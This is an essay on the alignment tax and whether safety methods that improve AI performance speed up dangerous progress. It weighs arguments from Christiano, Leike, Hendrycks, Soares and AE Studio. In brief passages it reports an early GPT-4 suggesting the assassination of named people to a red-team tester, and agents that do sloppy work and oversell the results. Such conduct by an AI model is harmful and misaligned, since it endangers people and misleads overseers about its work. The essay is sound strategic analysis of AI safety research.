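# Whether lowering the alignment tax is differentially good for safety

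## What the alignment tax is and what "differentially good" means

Most researchers on the subject call an AI system aligned when it tries to do what its operators want. Building such a system usually takes more of the researchers' time or more computing, or sacrifices some performance on tasks that customers care about. The alignment tax, which some writers call the safety tax, is this extra burden compared with building an unaligned system. A developer could avoid it by leaving out the safety work.

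Much technical safety research is meant to reduce the tax, on the reasoning that developers will adopt safety methods only if they add little burden. But the same research can make AI more useful, which attracts money and speeds up the whole field. People who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic still disagree about whether this trade is good.

### Paying the tax or shrinking it

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano organized the field around this cost in a 2019 conference talk, *AI alignment landscape*. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* credits him with separating two responses. One is to find ways to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers to bear the cost or by helping groups of them coordinate so that all bear it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented under the talk that policy work in this scheme consists of improving the ability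 to pay the tax and handling AI's effects on society.

The second response is to reduce the tax, which researchers can do in two ways. They can take a kind of AI that already looks easy to align, such as one whose beliefs people can read directly, and make it competitive. Or they can find a way to align the kind everyone already builds. The first approach is capabilities work on a chosen kind of AI, so the idea of tax reduction has included capability gains from the start.

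The size of the tax can affect how many developers adopt a safety method. In an invented example, ten developers have equally capable models, and the most performance each would give up for the method is 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 9%, 12% and 20%. If the method reduces performance by 10%, two developers adopt it. If research lowers this tax to 4%, six do. Persuading every developer to raise its limit by six percentage points, with the tax still at 10%, would also give six adopters.

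A lower tax does not necessarily make the field as a whole more capable. In the example, the two early adopters now have better models than before, but four other developers have accepted a loss they previously avoided. Together, the ten give up slightly more performance than they did (six times 4 points, against two times 10). The result depends on the developers' limits. If the four developers in the middle had all had limits of 3%, the same research would have won no new adopters and would only have improved the models of the two existing ones. If the tax falls below zero, all ten adopt the method, including those who care nothing for safety, and every one of them has a better model than anyone had at the start.

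### What developers actually pay

Developers build language models in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it only continues the text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write example answers, and the developer trains the model on them. People then compare several of the model's outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used this process to make InstructGPT from its base model GPT-3.

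Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the cost into three parts around the end of 2022, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned baseline. The first version of InstructGPT, for example, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the later training. Leike suggests turning such losses into money by asking how much extra computing the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to get back to the old level. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, computing doubles and the tax is 100%. (If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. The extra computing is really 30%, because those tasks would have needed one answer anyway.)

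A development tax is the cost of the researchers, human labellers, code and computing needed to align a model. Leike guesses that aligning InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model, so its share of the total could shrink as models grow. However, Leike expects companies to put larger teams on aligning more expensive models.

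The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3, this delay was about nine months. When Leike wrote about the tax, he thought OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three months because it could reuse code and data. The delay may not keep shrinking. Making the pipeline faster doesn't remove its reliance on people judging outputs, and Leike concedes that the pipeline will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

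In a competitive market, even a small alignment tax can be too much. Customers who rent a model through a programming interface can switch suppliers easily, and Leike thinks a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses, and its less restricted rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney spread more widely. Leike says this is weak evidence because the products also differed in other ways.

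Outside the market, a much higher tax could be tolerable. Suppose a laboratory uses AI to do the alignment research for its next model, and this work would cost 1% of the model's development budget before any tax. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which is a lot of money but hardly a reason to give up. Delay would still be a problem, because if alignment research falls behind capabilities, the only option left is to slow AI down, which Leike considers a very difficult coordination problem. The effect of lowering the tax therefore depends on which kind is lowered. Reducing the performance tax matters mostly for what companies sell, while reducing delay also matters for whether safety work keeps up with capabilities.

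### When the tax is negative

Sometimes alignment training makes a model better. People who compared outputs on prompts from OpenAI's own test site preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model, even when the base model had worked examples in its prompt. This is a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safety method makes the system more capable or more useful than it would otherwise be. The *alignment tax* entry on the forum LessWrong treats a tax of zero as the best possible case. The technology company AE Studio disputed that limit in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). Whether such methods deserve special support is a separate dispute.

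The measured tax depends on the baseline, though. InstructGPT beats a base model because a base model has not been trained to be helpful. The preference figure leaves out content restrictions, and Leike notes that these may carry a tax of their own when a model refuses legitimate requests. One can isolate that tax by comparing the released model with a helpful-only model, which has had the same training for usefulness but no training to refuse or avoid harm. The released model can have a large negative tax relative to the base model and a positive one relative to the helpful-only model. For a company deciding whether to add safety training, the second comparison seems more relevant, because hardly any customer wants a raw base model and skipping RLHF altogether was never a serious commercial option.

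Gains like InstructGPT's also worry critics of such research. A capabilities externality is a gain in general AI capability, or in the speed of AI progress, that safety research causes as a side effect. The term comes from economics, where an externality is an effect on people outside a transaction. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a checklist that researchers can use to look for such effects in their own work. It has questions about how a project improves safety more than general capabilities, and how the project might hasten the onset of existential risks. The paper's list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, alongside reasoning, planning and recursive self-improvement. By that list, most of what customers liked about InstructGPT counts as capability, even though the technique came from people working on alignment.

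Part of the disagreement about negative taxes arises because people use "alignment tax" for three different quantities. All three concern either transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did) or the development leading up to it.

- The gap between the easiest safe route and the easiest dangerous one: how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one.
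- The expected gap: how much harder the transformative AI that people are likely to build would be if it were safe, compared with the average over everything they are likely to build.
- The average effect on usefulness: how much the effort that goes into alignment takes away from what AI can do in general.

The InstructGPT result concerns the average effect on usefulness, so it doesn't show that safe AI has become easier to build than dangerous AI. Suppose there are five equally likely routes to transformative AI, three dangerous and two safe, each with a difficulty score. One piece of alignment research produces a technique that lowers the difficulty of every route by 2 points. Another produces a technique that works only in safe designs and lowers the difficulty of each safe route by 5 points. Both lower the average difficulty by 2 points, but only the second makes the safe routes easier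 relative to the dangerous ones.

| | Before | Saves 2 on every route | Saves 5 on safe routes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous routes | 10, 11, 12 | 8, 9, 10 | 10, 11, 12 |
| Safe routes | 14, 18 | 12, 16 | 9, 13 |
| Average difficulty, all routes | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| Easiest safe minus easiest dangerous | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Safe average minus overall average | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Both tricks lower the average difficulty from 13 to 11, so measured by usefulness they have the same negative tax. The first makes every route easier but leaves the dangerous route's lead unchanged. Only the second changes which route is easiest. The table treats all five routes as equally likely. In practice builders would drift towards whichever routes had become easier, but that drift would favour safety only in the last column. Whether a helpful side effect favours safety therefore depends on whether someone can get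 the helpfulness without the safety. For RLHF this seems possible, at least in part, since a helpful-only model is made this way.

### Where "differential" comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the underlying principle in *Existential Risks* (2002), calling it differential technological development. He argued that someone will probably break a ban on a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. On this view, an advance that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security (with an exception for advances made by countries one trusts). The trick that saves 2 points on every route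 is a fair example, except that it also makes the dangerous AI arrive sooner.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Differential progress* extends Bostrom's idea from technology to any progress that raises or lowers risk, including progress in institutions and ideas. Applied to AI, differential progress means advancing safety more than dangerous capability. In the funding note *AI alignment topics*, Christiano used nearly this test as a condition for grants, asking for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general.

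This test is harder to apply than it sounds. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) discusses cases where well-informed people reach opposite answers and each find their own obvious. Many analysts thought the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed would make an American first strike more likely, even though a shield looks purely defensive, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom's own paper recommended getting superintelligence early because it could help manage the risks of nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people now would class work on superintelligence as protective. He doubts that the category is defined well enough to be useful for long-run decisions, and suggests that anyone who uses it should keep re-evaluating what belongs in it.

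The words "more than" are also hard to apply, because progress in alignment and progress in capabilities have no obvious common unit. If a project brings alignment forward by two years and capabilities by one, it passes Christiano's test easily. But laws, international agreements and the habits of companies may need that lost year too, and the project did nothing to speed them up. The only common unit that seems to work is risk itself. Suppose that wider adoption of a safety method with a lower alignment tax takes two percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe. The research was differentially good if the faster pace of capabilities adds one point back, but not if it adds three, however much safer each individual model became.

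Both figures have to be counterfactual effects, meaning differences between what happened with the research and what would have happened without it. If another laboratory would have found the same trick six months later, the research added only six months of extra speed and safety. Developers may also respond to a safer method by taking more risk elsewhere, known as risk compensation, which reduces the benefit. The question for any particular tax reduction is whether, after these corrections, the lower tax reduces risk by more than the added speed raises it.

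## Arguments that cheaper safety is worth a faster pace, and arguments that it is not

In January 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing", because progress on each had helped the other. The remark set off a long debate in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, where Paul Christiano argued that safety researchers worry too much about speeding AI up. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, wanted them to worry more.

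Christiano disagreed with Altman. He thought the important question is how safe AI systems are by the time they reach a given level of capability, and that reaching that level sooner does not make them safer. Smarter systems make fewer mistakes, such as crashing a car or misreading a military crisis, but he considered these a small part of the danger. He also disagreed with people who would avoid any safety work that makes AI more useful. He thought they would give up realistic approaches to safety and gain very little time.

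### How much time the side effects cost

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If 10% more people worked on AI capabilities, progress would speed up by perhaps 3%. Researchers crowd into the same problems, and much of the progress depends on computing power, which extra people don't supply.
2. Safety researchers are not trying to speed AI up, so the same number of them would have a smaller effect.
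3. So if 10% of researchers work on safety and ignore side effects completely, overall progress speeds up by less than 1%.
4. Their research reduces risk by more than such a small delay would.
5. Safety researchers should therefore not give up useful work because of its side effects.

Christiano calls the 1% figure a rough guess, which people should check against the facts of each case. The drop from 3% to under 1% is his judgement and doesn't follow from the other premises.

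A 1% faster pace is easier to judge when converted into time. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, it would instead arrive in 10 ÷ 1.01 = 9.9 years, about five weeks sooner. (If it were only three years away, it would arrive eleven days sooner.) To justify the faster pace, all the safety research done in those ten years has to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by more than five extra weeks would have. If a year of delay would reduce the risk by two percentage points, five weeks would reduce it by about 0.2 points. If a year would reduce it by ten points, five weeks would reduce it by about one. Even one point seems a small reduction to expect from a tenth of all AI researchers.

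However, researchers who avoided side effects would move to other safety topics, so the fair comparison is with what they could achieve there. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by 5 points when people choose topics freely, and by 4.5 points when they keep to topics without side effects. Avoiding side effects then gives up half a point of risk reduction for five weeks of delay, which is worthwhile only if a year of delay is worth more than about five points. Christiano's case is weaker if researchers lose less by switching.

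In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI company Conjecture objects that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own. This objection doesn't apply to the 1% estimate, which already covers all safety researchers combined.

The other objection is that early gains compound. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment and the money grows by 20% a year, the extra sum is about $12 billion after ten years. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that under exponential growth, compounding doesn't bring the date any further forward. If the whole field has $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year, the extra $2 billion puts it 40 days ahead. Ten years later it is still 40 days ahead, because everything else has grown in proportion. The speedup is therefore the time the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain.

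Shah's reply covers a single jump, but not a discovery that permanently raises the growth rate by attracting more money or better researchers. If the discovery raised growth from 20% to 21% a year, the field would reach its ten-year level about five months early, and the lead would keep widening.

A commenter under the Altman interview argued that safety researchers matter more than their numbers suggest, because they are unusually good at picturing advanced AI and have had some of the field's most valuable ideas. The commenter's main example was Christiano's own early work on human feedback. Christiano replied that AI companies overrate clever ideas compared with spending money on larger models. He thought that when people who care about safety did speed AI up, they did it mostly by deliberately scaling up models, as when OpenAI trained GPT-3. His 1% figure excludes such projects. That is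 reasonable when deciding whether to do research that lowers the alignment tax, but the figure would be misleading as an estimate of the safety community's total effect on AI's pace.

Christiano also doubts that losing this time is entirely bad. If nobody draws out what existing models can do, people underestimate AI for longer and then face a more sudden change. Researchers call this unused capability an overhang. The Conjecture essay argues in response that removing an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner. For a few years, only a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew that models do better when they write out their reasoning first. Once the trick was public, AI companies trained models to do it. One commenter on the essay concluded that removing an overhang is clearly good only if someone was almost certain to remove it anyway and the early demonstration attracts no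 further money or ideas. Any safety method that improves a popular product will probably fail the second condition.

### Work that extra people cannot shorten

Five weeks may be worth much more to some kinds of research than to others. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to researchers who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. His argument has four steps:

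1. Some alignment work is parallelizable, meaning that more people can finish it sooner. Some is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before.
2. The serial part will take longest, so it decides when alignment is finished.
3. Most research that people defend in this way advances the parallelizable part and brings advanced AI closer.
4. Such research therefore uses up time that the serial part needs, and gives little in return.

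Soares illustrates this with invented figures. In his example, aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that can be worked on at the same time, but each takes one person 25 years, and adding more people would not speed it up. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Research that brings AGI two years closer would leave too little time for the four problems, even if it also completed the other 900 person-years of work.

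The same figures show why "two units of alignment for one of capabilities" can be a bad trade. Suppose 60 people would finish the parallelizable part in year 15. A new project attracts 30 more people, so they finish it in year 10, but the project also brings AGI forward by two years. That gains five years on the parallelizable part for two lost, but alignment as a whole still finishes in year 25 because the serial problems take as long as before.

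But the result depends heavily on the numbers. The project in the table always saves five years of parallelizable work and brings AGI two years closer, while the other numbers vary.

| Longest serial problem | Parallelizable work ends | AGI arrives | Alignment without the project | Alignment with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | year 15, or 10 with the project | year 26, or 24 | in time | too late |
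| 20 years | year 15, or 10 | year 26, or 24 | in time | in time |
| 25 years | year 15, or 10 | year 20, or 18 | too late | too late |
| 10 years | year 30, or 25 | year 28, or 26 | too late | in time |

The project turns success into failure only if the longest serial problem would have been solved in the two years the project takes away. Nobody knows how long that problem takes. If every length from 0 to 50 years is equally likely, the chance that it falls within a given two-year gap is 4%, and the chance for a five-week gap is 0.2%. So someone could accept everything Soares believes about serial work and still think the harm is small, if Christiano is right about how much time is lost.

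Soares would reply that the benefit is smaller still. He thinks the parallelizable part is not the bottleneck. Even if many more people took up alignment once dangerous AI was close, which he doubts, they could not shorten the serial part. Suppose AGI is 26 years away and the parallelizable part has a 95% chance of being finished in time anyway. If the serial part is as uncertain as before, its chance is 52%, so the chance that both are ready is 52% × 95%, or 49.4%. A project that guarantees the parallelizable part is finished in time but brings AGI two years closer lowers that to 48%, whatever its ratio of alignment to capabilities progress. A project that brings AGI only five weeks closer breaks even if it raises the 95% to just 95.4%. In this example, the absolute loss of time matters far more than the ratio researchers often quote.

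#### Is alignment really that serial?

Soares draws his evidence for long serial problems from the history of science. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without years of solitary thought. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong concepts, which a new generation has to replace, and alignment might need several such rounds. By that standard he considers even 25 years fast. He is more favourable to abstract research on what goals and optimization are, even where it might advance capabilities, partly because he thinks it makes progress on the serial part.

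All of his examples are theories. A commenter pointed out that engineering is much easier to divide among people, as wartime technology shows. Another replied that alignment is not yet engineering, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers become useful once someone does. This seems right if alignment requires a full theory. But a third commenter thought that practical know-how might be enough to align AI at about human level, and that people could use those systems to help align the next ones. In that case, researchers would not need to solve the 25-year problems before the first AGI.

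It may also be impossible to tell in advance which serial problems are worth spending 25 years on. One reply to Soares was that researchers learn where to direct their effort partly from parallelizable work. Some research is also hard to classify. Scalable oversight, for example, tries to help people supervise AI on tasks they can't judge unaided. A commenter who asked Soares about it noted that such methods often improve capabilities when they work, and that several alignment plans depend on them.

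Capabilities research has serial parts too. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research institute Epoch AI, argues that doubling the number of researchers does not double progress, because separate teams can find the same algorithm. Training runs and experiments also depend partly on the results of earlier ones. This supports Christiano's premise that extra people add little speed. It also means that a side effect brings AGI much closer only if it shortens the serial part of capabilities research. Soares probably thinks that little of that part remains.

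*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* includes a proposal to get around the serial problem by funding a hundred or a thousand small teams, on the assumption that 1% of them succeed. That improves the chance that someone solves a 25-year problem, but each team would still need 25 years. AI assistance could shorten that time. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* reports that AI agents became much more useful for safety research within six months, though less so for conceptual work than for experiments. But *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* contains a forecast that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do. If both are right, the conceptual work that Soares cares about most will be the last to benefit.

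The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. One of Soares's critics cared most about the period between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of it would be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. By that estimate, shortening a five-year period by five weeks would reduce the value of the future by at most about 0.03%. Another commenter expected people to build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of, which would leave no such period to lengthen.

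### A rule against side effects

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed in 2022 that researchers should not try to make this trade at all. Their argument, with the reasons that Hendrycks added under the Altman interview, is roughly this:

1. Faster progress in general capabilities brings catastrophic risks closer.
2. Researchers who weigh the safety of their own work against its side effects will tend to favour themselves, since the effects are uncertain and competition rewards capable models.
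3. More than a dozen lines of safety research can make progress without adding to general capabilities.
4. Researchers should therefore choose those lines, and should measure what their methods do to general capabilities as well as to safety.

Hendrycks agrees that the ultimate goal is for the world to get more safety for a given amount of capability, but he separates this goal from the procedure people should follow day to day. Similarly, a company may want its staff to spend money where it does the most good and still forbid them to approve their own expenses.

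Hendrycks and Woodside reject working on general capabilities for years in order to have something to study. But the rule does not require researchers to make models worse on purpose, which would only discourage developers from using the method. Hendrycks and Woodside also accept that any further progress on safety might one day require some gain in capabilities.

For image recognition, Hendrycks measures general capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a large standard set of labelled photographs. Training a model to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool it, usually lowers that accuracy, so this research passes the test. Other aims need to be split up. Truthfulness, for instance, combines accuracy, calibration (being confident about as often as one is right) and honesty (reporting what the system internally represents as true). Hendrycks and Woodside count accuracy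 as a capability and the other two as safety. Learning from people's preferences often fails the test, because people prefer smarter models. For example, a system that learns which summaries people like also learns to write good summaries. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend teaching AI ethical values instead, which contain much less information about how to do tasks.

This rule would exclude much of RLHF. Christiano thought it would also exclude much other safety research, because unreliable AI is hard to sell. Robustness research that works in practice and research that stops AI from confidently stating falsehoods both make products more valuable. He expects many kinds of safety progress to come from solving problems that users already have, and a strict rule would delay that progress indefinitely.

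He also expressed the trade-off as safety progress minus X times the acceleration, where X is the amount of safety that one unit of acceleration cancels. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, while another takes similar labour and produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The first has an infinitely better ratio of safety to capabilities, but the second scores 10 − X against the first's 1, so it is the better choice whenever X is below 9. Always choosing the cleaner project makes sense only if X is very high, and Christiano had not seen a reasonable calculation that supports such a value.

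Part of this disagreement is about which side effects of safety work to count. A method that stops a driving system from misreading altered road signs might increase car sales without improving ImageNet accuracy. Christiano would count the sales as a side effect, while Hendrycks does not equate general capabilities with whatever makes AI more valuable. Hendrycks concedes that safer systems attract customers and could speed AI up a little, but he thinks this matters much less than direct work on capabilities. He adds that anyone who worried about such small effects would also have to stop talking about AI risk, because doing so attracts investors.

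People disagree about how much interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, also improves capabilities. Christiano suspected that useful insights into models would have sizeable side effects. Hendrycks could not think of any leading model whose gain in accuracy came from this research. Another commenter pointed to a recent language model design as a sign that this might change.

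Hendrycks would change his classification if the evidence changed. If robustness research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he expects that many capabilities researchers would take it up, and he thinks safety researchers should then leave. This is sensible advice for avoiding wasted effort, but it doesn't show that staying would do harm. Safety researchers who stay speed up progress very little if others would make the same discoveries anyway.

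### Safety that makes AI easier to deploy

Lowering the alignment tax can also do harm even if it adds nothing to a model's abilities. *When is AI safety research harmful?* describes a world in which household robots without basic safety work would kill babies while cleaning, so nobody could sell them. Safety research fixes these obvious failures, which makes the robots profitable. If abilities then improve in sudden jumps, the systems look safe until they reach a level where the fixes fail.

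The reply is that safety research very probably lowers the risk from any AGI that someone does deploy. The overall risk is the chance of deployment multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if deployment happens. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone deploys a dangerous kind of AI and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, which makes 10% overall. If safety research raises the chance of deployment to 80% but halves the chance of catastrophe given deployment to 10%, the overall risk falls to 8%. If it lowers that second chance only to 15%, the overall risk rises to 12%. Fixing minor failures is therefore risky mainly when the same fix does little about the major ones.

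A high alignment tax may also help reckless companies. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is the probability of catastrophe) assumes that, without regulation, only cautious companies adopt safeguards that carry a tax, and that these safeguards slow them down. Reckless companies then take the lead, which grows because better models attract investment and help to build their successors. The writer thinks the weakest step may be the claim that caution slows a company down, and concludes that more effort should go into policy. But the argument also supports lowering the tax, because a safeguard without one gives reckless companies no advantage. The safety organization FAR.AI drew this conclusion in its *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, which urged researchers to develop methods so good that everyone would want them. It used RLHF as the model,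 because no law requires it and companies that skip it fall behind.

### Reasoning that can justify anything

Most of the ways a project might help alignment lie in the future, so researchers have a lot of freedom in estimating them. One reader of Soares's argument objected that people can reach any verdict by such reasoning, and will usually conclude that their current work is good on balance. Using the arguments above, a researcher who wants to continue a project can choose a low value for a week of delay, call the work serial, or describe a gain in accuracy as a gain in honesty.

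Conjecture's essay argues that because investors, journals and the press all reward more capable models, arguments for advancing capabilities are likely to appear sooner and in greater numbers than good arguments against. One group can also go ahead without the consent of the others. If ten groups judge a harmful project independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. The essay therefore calls for an overwhelming case, rather than a merely plausible one, before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment.

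Shah did not recognize these incentives from the two alignment groups where he had worked. He thought that many alignment researchers feel uncomfortable about contributing to the danger, get more respect from friends and colleagues for working on safety, and would rather solve philosophical or mathematical puzzles than do machine-learning engineering. These pressures could bias them towards condemning useful work. Shah also pointed out that the small-share argument is only that a harm is small, so nobody could use it to defend pure capabilities research.

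Motivated reasoning is a good reason to distrust a researcher's verdict on their own project, but it doesn't establish whether the project is harmful. It would help if researchers wrote down how many weeks they expect a method to speed up AI development and how much risk they expect it to remove, because critics would then have definite estimates to dispute. Measuring capabilities alongside safety, as Hendrycks and Woodside ask, would help with part of these estimates, though benchmarks can't measure how much investment a method attracts.

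### The facts in dispute

Most of the people in these arguments want the same outcome and would probably agree on many projects if they agreed on the following:

- **The size of the acceleration.** Christiano puts it below 1% for all safety research together. Hendrycks thinks that single projects have had large effects, and his main example is InstructGPT, which he believes brought ChatGPT much closer.
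- **What a delay is worth.** A year matters a great deal if alignment needs decades of serial theory and would just about be finished in time. It matters much less if a practical craft will do, or if the theory would come far too late anyway.
- **How good the alternatives are.** Hendrycks believes that researchers can find plenty of valuable work without side effects. Christiano expects much of the best work to have them.
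- **What sets the pace of AI.** If money from products does, then almost any safety method that customers like will speed AI up. If research on general capabilities matters far more, a method can be commercially popular and still have little effect on the date.

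## Whether a safety method that improves performance is capabilities work

If customers like a safety method, it brings money into AI, and critics count that against it. AE Studio counts it in the method's favour. Its argument in *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes roughly like this:

1. Competition and enormous potential profits pull every developer towards more capable AI, and nobody is likely to stop this.
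2. Developers in such a race adopt whatever makes their models more capable, whether or not they care about safety.
3. A safety method with no tax gives them no reason to refuse it. A method that also adds capability gives them a reason to want it.
4. Researchers should therefore look for methods that add both, because developers will adopt them without persuasion.

The best case AE Studio can imagine is a method that would remove the existential risk and improve models so much that nobody could compete without it. Like FAR.AI, it offers RLHF as an example, though a weak one. AE Studio doesn't recommend pressing ahead with capabilities until such methods exist. It also worries about safetywashing, or presenting general capability improvements as safety improvements.

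*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide written mostly for capabilities researchers, makes a similar assumption about incentives. It recommends alignment topics because the field is underexplored, overlaps with basic problems in machine learning, and can help launch products.

The premise that nobody can slow the race looks less secure than it did in 2024. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have advocated a coordinated slowdown. If a slowdown is possible, extra capability does more harm, because it uses up time that an agreement could have provided. AE Studio allowed for this in 2024, writing that its case depended on circumstances at the time.

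### The comparison with solar power

In February 2025, AE Studio adapted the argument for American policymakers in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*. The essay also appears on AE Studio's site under Judd Rosenblatt's name, with the title *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30, thanks to research, government support and mass production. Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas, switched to renewable power in 2015 because it was cheaper and its price was steadier. AE Studio expects alignment to go through the same change, from an expensive extra to the option buyers choose out of self-interest.

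The comparison fails because solar power pollutes far less than the coal or gas power it replaces, while a safety method may remove only part of the danger from an AI system. Suppose a region's coal plants cause 100 units of pollution and solar panels could meet the same demand with 5. Even if cheap power doubles demand, pollution falls to 10. Now suppose a safety method halves the danger from each AI system but makes the systems so useful that companies deploy three times as many. The total danger rises from 100 units to 150. To break even, the method would have to remove two thirds of the danger from each system, and more if the extra revenue also pays for more dangerous successors.

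The comparison works better if the safer AI replaces a more dangerous one that someone would have built just as soon. One reader of the essay argued that, with capabilities accelerating, it is better for alignment to advance more than it otherwise would. Another replied that this would be right if such work did not affect when advanced AI arrives, but that it does.

Solar power is also a poor example of adoption without persuasion. It cost more than fossil fuels for decades, and governments had to be willing to support it. AE Studio wants similar help for alignment, including grants, computing credits and preference in government contracts. This is a reasonable case for supporting alignment methods until the alignment tax falls, which is different from finding a method whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks from the start.

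### Objections and replies

A commenter on AE Studio's first post argued that a technique which can serve two purposes does not have a negative tax. The commenter proposed making an AI agent think through the consequences of an action before taking it. A developer can have the agent consider whether the action will work, what it will cost, whether it is ethical, or all three. Thinking ahead improves performance, but the ethical check takes slightly more time, so the safety part still has a small positive tax. The commenter thought the same was true of RLHF, because raters who rewarded only helpfulness would probably produce a more capable model.

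AE Studio replied that there are two kinds of technique. Some can improve either alignment or capabilities, depending on how a developer uses them, and AE Studio agreed that thinking ahead is one of these. Others improve both by their very nature, and it gave RLHF as the best example. The distinction is useful, but RLHF seems to be on the wrong side of it, because developers can use it to make a helpful-only model. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe one, an early GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. A tester who posed as an opponent of AI got it to suggest assassinating leaders in the field, by name. (OpenAI never meant to release that version.)

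AE Studio's proposal to build AI that treats other people's interests as part of its own goals is a better candidate for a technique that must serve both aims. One critic objected that an agent pursuing one goal must do worse at it if it also has to serve another. AE Studio answered that other people's interests would be among the agent's own goals, and that many social skills may depend on this design. That is possible, but a good swindler can predict what people want without caring about it. To show that the technique must serve both aims, someone would have to remove the agent's concern for others and find that it lost the social skills too.

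Another difficulty is that "useful" and "aligned" partly measure the same thing in a chatbot, since a model that ignores its instructions is neither. AE Studio pointed out that GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than its base model, but this comparison was bound to favour training. A commenter said that under a real tax, the base model would occasionally write expert code with a deliberate security hole, while the trained model would reliably write honest, beginner-level code. Another commenter raised the same baseline problem as with InstructGPT. GPT-4's training mixes learning to answer questions with learning to refuse dangerous requests, and the commenter added that learning to answer questions arguably makes a model more dangerous.

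AE Studio came closest to answering this objection when it told a different commenter that RLHF changes much more than what a model refuses to do. This is true, but much of what else RLHF changes is how helpful the model is, so the objection stands. Usefulness and alignment are easier to tell apart on work that is hard for people to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI agents that do sloppy work on such tasks and oversell the results.

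The LessWrong user tailcalled expanded the objection in *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*. RLHF trains models to avoid actions that people recognize as bad. Tailcalled argues that this hides the failures alignment researchers need to study and persuades people that the problem is under control. Tailcalled also argues that RLHF brings the danger closer by making AI more profitable. Companies can use RLHF to train models that remove spam, but tailcalled thinks spammers can more easily use it to train models that sound human and sell more.

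AE Studio agreed that RLHF has not solved alignment, but replied that companies would otherwise have pushed ahead with no safety technique at all, and that without RLHF or something like it, current models would explain to anyone how to make anthrax. But tailcalled saw such misuse as a normal part of new technology, and fears open conflict between AI systems that is too fast and complicated for human raters to follow. In tailcalled's view, a model's habit of refusing bad requests would do little about such a conflict. They therefore disagree about RLHF largely because they expect different catastrophes. In late 2026, AE Studio describes RLHF as a method that shapes how a model behaves without aligning the underlying model.

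A reader of the 2025 essay asked whether a government could tell if AI companies were presenting ordinary product development as alignment work to collect the subsidies. AE Studio's own list of ten "alignment" techniques that improve performance suggests that this would be difficult. Four of the ten improve results on mathematics, common-sense questions or planning. In one of these, a model generates several answers to a planning problem, then combines and refines them into a better one. AE Studio counts this as aligning the model's reasoning process, but a product team could develop the same technique without considering safety.

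Guest and colleagues think this kind of capture is most likely when a funder gives out large sums under a broad or vague definition of alignment. They suggest asking applicants to explain in detail how a project reduces risk, and then having critics attack the explanation.

### Three tests for a method

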